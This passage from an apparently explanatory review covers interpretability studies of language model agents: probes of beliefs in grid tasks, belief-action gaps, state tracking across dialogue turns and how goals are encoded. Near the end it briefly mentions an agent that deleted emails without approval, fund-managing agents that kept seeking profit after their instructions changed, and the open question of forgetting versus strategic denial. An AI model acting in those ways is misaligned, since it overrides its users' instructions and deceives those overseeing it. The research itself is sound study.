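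The researchers also tried to change the agent's moves by replacing its activations with ones copied from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Doing this at a single layer, one of the model's successive stages of processing text, never changed the move in 456 attempts, while doing it at every layer always did. This shows that the model uses the information about the grid, but not that it uses the particular map the probe decoded, because copying every layer is close to giving the model a different grid as input.

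The result still has some value for interpreting slips, because it shows that a wrong move can be a sensible step towards the right goal if the agent's internal map is slightly wrong. It also gives a way to count such moves, but the count isn't yet reliable enough to estimate how many of the agent's errors have this cause.

The experiment didn't test memory, because the agent could see everything it needed. Arghal and colleagues first tried grids in which most cells stayed hidden until the agent came near, and gave it a record of its past moves. GPT-OSS-20B walked into walls, retraced its steps needlessly and headed for known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model at the time, made most of the same mistakes. Both focused on their current position and rarely took their past moves into account. The researchers dropped these grids because they couldn't tell whether the mistakes came from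 a lack of ability or a lack of goal-directedness, a problem that state-tracking slips also have.

### Correct beliefs and wrong moves

In a follow-up, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tested the same model on a 9 × 9 grid with a key and a locked door. They measured how far its moves departed from its decoded beliefs:

belief-action gap = expected value of the best action − expected value of the action taken

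The expected values are averages over the possible states, weighted by the probe's probabilities. Suppose a probe gives a 90% chance that the shop agent represents its bill as unpaid. Paying is worth 1 if the bill is unpaid and 0 if it isn't, and not paying is worth the reverse. If the agent doesn't pay, the gap is 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8. If the probe gives only a 10% chance, not paying is the best action and the gap is 0. A small gap would support the explanation that the agent lost information, while a large one would point to some other cause.

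In the grid, the average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, but the decoded beliefs became less precise. The probe placed the agent within one cell of its true position 95.5% of the time before reasoning and only 60.8% of the time afterwards. So the agent's moves apparently improved for some reason other than more precise beliefs.

The gap also depends on the values the researchers inferred from the agent's moves. Before the agent reasoned, this value model predicted 29.2% of moves in new situations, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing. Afterwards it predicted 45.2%. Some of the change in the gap may therefore come from better estimates of what the agent preferred.

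In a more direct test, the researchers asked separate copies of the model about the grid while it was reasoning. In 161 cases its preferred move changed from right to wrong, and in 66 of these all six of its answers about the current state stayed correct. In three cases the researchers chose as illustrations, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and then walked into it. Missing facts about the grid don't explain such errors well.

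Changing the model's written reasoning had much more effect than editing its activations. When Okcu and colleagues added a sentence recommending the model's second choice, the model switched to it in every case where its confidence in its first choice was below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases where its confidence was at least 95%. Pushing the activations towards a chosen move worked 3.6% of the time, the same as pushing them in a random direction. So one bad sentence in an agent's reasoning could cause a slip even when a probe shows that the agent has the right information. But these grids were also fully visible, and the model received no record of its earlier moves.

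### Following changes through a conversation

Research on information that changes over time is more relevant to state-tracking slips. In May 2026, *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* described the internal workings of such updates as still unexplored outside toy models. Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Lost with a Map*, have since studied them in eight models that turned customers' requests into database searches. A customer might ask for a hotel in the north and later change this to the centre.

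Just before each search, linear probes could usually tell which kinds of request were active, such as an area or a price range. Probes for the exact values were 96–99% accurate where the customer had stated them, but only 18–31% accurate three turns later, just before the search. The model still had access to the earlier text, so this drop doesn't mean it had lost the values. When the researchers supplied the name of the field, such as "area", the same probe's accuracy rose to 62–94%.

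An update didn't erase the old value. After a customer changed a request, probes could identify both the old and the new value where each had appeared, with about 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The old value also kept some influence. When the researchers blocked a model's attention to a value that was still current, its preference for that value fell by an average of 14.7 units on a logarithmic scale. When the customer had already replaced the value, it fell by 6.3 units. If a supplier cuts its price from $400 to $380, the shop agent may therefore pay $400 because the old price still influences its choice.

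Outdated mentions of a value caused some of the models' real errors. Hiding the old mention corrected 17 of the 28 cases (61%) where a small Qwen model searched for an outdated value, and 47 of 121 (39%) for a small Llama model. Hiding unrelated text corrected only 7–11%.

Dokme and Heck also sorted the requests that models left out of their searches. The Qwen model left out 687. They then supplied only the name of the missing field and let the model fill in the value:

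| What the measurements showed | Omissions | Corrected by naming the field |
|---|---|---|
| No sign that the request was active | 230 | 48% |
| Request active, but the model preferred a wrong value | 38 | 13% |
| Request active and no wrong value preferred | 197 | 93% |
| Unclear | 222 | 55% |

The 93% partly reflects the method, because the researchers also supplied the field's name when they measured which value the model preferred. But the 197 omissions are still hard to fit into the four readings. They don't match the lost-information reading as it stands, because no information was missing and no false belief was visible. They are also weak evidence that the model had no goal, since supplying a single field name usually produced the right search.

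*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) uses the term "state drift" for a related failure, in which an agent acts on outdated or incomplete information even though the current version is in its context. Better retrieval doesn't help in such cases. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) found a similar pattern by questioning models in long dialogues. In 84% of one set of failures, the model could still recall the rule it had broken, though the sample was small and the uncertainty range is 68% to 93%. But *Ask the World Before Acting* (2026) found that in long spatial tasks, agents' beliefs about their surroundings tended to go wrong before their actions did, as the lost-information reading predicts.

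*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models on sequences of 20,000 letters, the longest texts in this line of work. The letters came from an artificial source that moves between hidden states. The best way to predict the next letter is to keep a running estimate of the source's current state. Linear probes recovered this estimate from the models' activations over the last quarter of the sequence, with R² values of 0.83 to 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. Editing the activations to represent a different estimate shifted the model's predictions to match.

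This is good evidence that models can keep an up-to-date estimate late in a long text. However, the main model typically predicted no better than a program that used only the last three to five letters, so the task doesn't test whether a model can remember one early fact, such as a promise made on Monday. The models also only made predictions and had no goal to pursue.

These studies fill only part of the gap that the grid experiments left. They show that probes can follow changing information across several turns and that some slips happen while the correct information is still present in the activations. But none decodes an agent's beliefs throughout a long task in which the agent has made its own commitments or could gain from breaking them. The studies therefore can't yet distinguish forgetting from strategic denial.

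### Where a goal is stored

Researchers can use similar methods to look for the goal itself. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model lists of two to four small tasks, such as checking a list for palindromes. They found 122 attention heads (components that gather information from earlier text) whose combined output carried information about the next task. They read that output by inserting it into another run of the same model and asking what operation was under way. The answer matched the next task more than 90% of the time, even three tokens before the model began to write the code.

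The output also affected what the model did. When the researchers inserted it into a program in a different programming language, the model wrote code for the same task in that language about 87% of the time, without copying the exact words.

The signal lasted while the model carried out the task, but a model of this type can't pass it from token to token for that long, because each step uses up a layer. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model instead keeps re-reading the task list, compares it with the work done so far and picks what remains. To test this, they made a broader set of 250 heads read a different task list while the rest of the model read the original. The model switched to the next task on the other list about 94% of the time. The evidence that the model compares the list with completed work was weaker. When they transferred the heads' record of progress from another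 run, the model chose the predicted task 57% of the time, compared with 3% for randomly chosen heads.

If agents generally work this way, a goal lasts only as long as the text that states it. A summary that rewrites the instructions would change what the agent pursues from the next step on, as may have happened to the agent that deleted emails without approval. This dependence on the text would also explain why some fund-managing agents switched goals as soon as researchers edited their instructions. But other agents in that trial kept seeking profit, so a long record of past actions can sometimes outweigh the stated goal.

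Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether such a mechanism amounts to having a goal. Cohen and Levesque's agents keep a goal until they achieve it or believe they can't. Rao and Georgeff's agents consult a stored plan at every cycle, which is closer to re-reading. The Qwen model also had an easy job, since its short prompts spelled out every task. Models of this size did not reliably keep pursuing a task when the researchers introduced an unexpected obstacle.
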